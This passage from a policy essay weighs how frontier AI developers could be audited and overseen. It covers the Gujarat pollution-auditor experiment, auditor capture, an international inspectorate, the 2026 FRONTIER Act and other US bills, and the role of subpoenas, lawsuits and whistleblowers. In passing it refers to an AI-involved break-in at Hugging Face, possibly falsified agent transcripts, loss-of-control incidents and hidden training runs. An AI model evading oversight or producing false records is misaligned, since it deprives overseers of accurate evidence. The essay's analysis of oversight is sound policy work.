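The paper makes a good case for auditing the whole company. An auditor can assess the best-known product correctly and still miss a riskier system elsewhere. For example, an AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's public chatbot would have missed the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the paper's account of what each level would catch is based on judgement and on experience in other industries. Several of its authors also work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business if the law required such evaluations.

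### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, the Indian state where the Surat sensor trials later took place. Gujarat required many plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years:

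1. Each plant in the new system received an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Engineers from technical colleges repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from choosing better auditors.

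The four changes were made together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The first two are easy to copy for AI. A government could charge developers a levy, use it to pay auditors, and assign the auditors at random. But there are only a handful of leading developers and qualified auditors, so auditors would soon be assigned to developers they had audited before. The side contracts that Chinese cities gave their air-monitoring firms suggest that AI auditors should also be barred from selling other services to companies they might audit.

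A second auditor can check some findings by repeating the measurement, for example by rerunning a fairness test on the same applicants or recomputing a sample of the training. It can't check an opinion that a company's safeguards are adequate this way.

### The charge of capture

Critics of private oversight fear that companies will pick the most lenient regulator and that strict ones will go out of business. They usually cite credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose mortgage securities they rated. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The housing crash would have hurt many of these securities regardless of who paid for the ratings, but the commission included pressure from paying clients among the causes. New York's hiring audits had a milder form of the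 problem, since employers chose the auditor and some kept bad results private.

Proponents propose several safeguards. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to audit private regulators and set the terms on which they compete. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving to or from an AI company. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American corporate accountants. From AAL-3 upward, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit.

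That last condition matters most, judging by Gujarat, and it should probably apply at the lower levels too. The paper recommends using those levels now, so without it the earliest audits would be the most exposed to pressure from clients.

### An international body

A domestic auditor cannot reassure a foreign rival. For an agreement between the United States and China, Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits might be necessary, with security-cleared inspectors from more than one country. The two states would probably have to build the verification equipment together, because neither would trust equipment the other had made alone.

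The International Atomic Energy Agency is the obvious model for an AI inspectorate, but its history shows how little inspectors can do by themselves. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration. North Korea refused to let them visit two more sites, and in 1993 the agency's board referred the case to the UN Security Council. The Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. Member states could not agree on an effective response, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

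An AI training run may last only months, which would leave less time for such a dispute. An agreement would therefore have to specify in advance what happens when a state refuses an inspection. For instance, it could allow the other states to treat the refusal as a violation.

### The FRONTIER Act and other US proposals

Of the several bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed on auditing. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. It was referred to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. OpenAI supports mandatory third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

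The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of checks on developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety plan. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which would report at least every six months on whether the plan and the safeguards are adequate. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom, which developed the idea, compares this second check to a crash test.

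The bill sets no numerical standard like the one a car must meet in a crash test. It defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Each verifier would propose its own measures, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would approve them. A private firm might therefore have to weigh new medicines against a small chance of mass death. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make that kind of decision.

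Under the bill, the developer would choose its own verifier, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. But the Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce a finding, a check similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy. That exception encourages candour, though it may also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable fault. Victims of a disaster could almost never sue a verifier, since it would be liable only for wilful misconduct. This removes a strong reason to be careful, though few firms would take the work without some such protection.

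The bill would also fix a weakness in California's SB 53 by requiring developers to report stolen weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified once OpenAI noticed it. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, initially for up to 45 days, and fine a developer that disobeyed up to $10 million a day for each violation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

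In exchange, states could no longer impose their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. This could override a new California law, SB 813, under which the state will designate its own verification organisations. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that California has also enacted AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits the law covers.

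Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan bill in September, according to LaCasse. A Senate aide and a lobbyist told Reuters that senators were considering a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

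Brian Schatz and Mark Warner also proposed a Senate bill that month. It would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell called for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

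None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce them again.

### Whether to publish the results

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit within 30 days. The developer could redact trade secrets, security details and its "risk-prevention mechanisms", a category that might cover most of a safety audit. Officials could see the full text of the licensed verifiers' reports and challenge excessive redactions, but the public could not obtain the full text through a freedom of information request.

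In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups urged the Senate to go further and require evaluations that are transparent as well as independent. Critics of an earlier draft of the House bill feared that its audits and data-sharing would expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Better reasons for secrecy are that a report explaining how to get past a model's safeguards is useful to criminals, and that a developer can train its next model on any test questions that become public.

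But outsiders cannot judge an auditor whose work they never see. Because the reports were online, Gerchick and colleagues were able to discover that some New York audits used random scores. A sensible minimum would be to publish each audit's scope, methods, access and conclusion immediately, and to hold back weaknesses until the developer has fixed them. The Act requires verifiers to describe any limits on their access, and regulators should not let developers redact that part.

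### The case for ordinary law

These institutions would take years to set up, and much of what has gone wrong so far did not result from a lack of technology. New York's officials overlooked faults in documents that anyone could read. OpenAI had the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders needed permission and time to study them. Surat's first trial had working sensors but no fines. Governments could reasonably start by spending money on staff and using the powers they already have. A hundred more evaluators at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, less than 1% of what the smallest developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends on AI.

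A subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify, can obtain evidence that no sensor would record, such as an email in which an engineer warned about a test. The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it did not need a new AI law.

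Lawsuits can force disclosure too. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the case goes ahead, the state can demand evidence about those safeguards, a subject that METR's agreement with OpenAI had excluded.

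Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm while leaving the method to them. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It saves $100 million on average, so a company liable for the whole disaster should take it. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, the precaution saves it only $20 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Liability therefore works well for a biased hiring tool but badly for the largest risks, unless the law requires companies to carry enough insurance.

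Whistleblowers can expose what a company has left out of its records. According to LaCasse, the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned about the race to build self-improving models, was a large part of the motivation for the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune talks. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the first draft of the House bill would have banned retaliation against whistleblowers. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such section, which is strange because the protection would take few resources to provide.

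### Where ordinary law comes too late

California sued four months after the break-in. A court may establish what OpenAI knew, whether it could have foreseen the attack and whether its safeguards were adequate, but only because Hugging Face noticed the intruders. The FTC can act on a deceptive claim before anyone is hurt, though it still needs a reason to suspect one. If a hidden training run has not yet harmed anybody, there is no victim whose case a court could hear, and an agency has no obvious reason to ask about it.

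Courts also depend on the records a company kept. A judge in the California case would receive the same partly unreliable transcripts as METR. The threat of prosecution discourages people from forging evidence but does not make a false log easier to recognise.

Relying on companies' promises may also encourage them to promise less, because an agency can punish a company for misleading the public about its safety practices. In November, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, predicted more investigations in the coming year and told companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

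Reports from insiders are a more promising way to discover a hidden run, provided enough people know about it. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to 18%. It would be lower still if the staff share loyalties or fears.

Ordinary law is weakest across borders. An American court can order OpenAI to produce its files but has no practical way to make a Chinese state laboratory do the same, and a Chinese court could not compel an American laboratory either. An employee who exposed a secret state project might face prison rather than a lawsuit.
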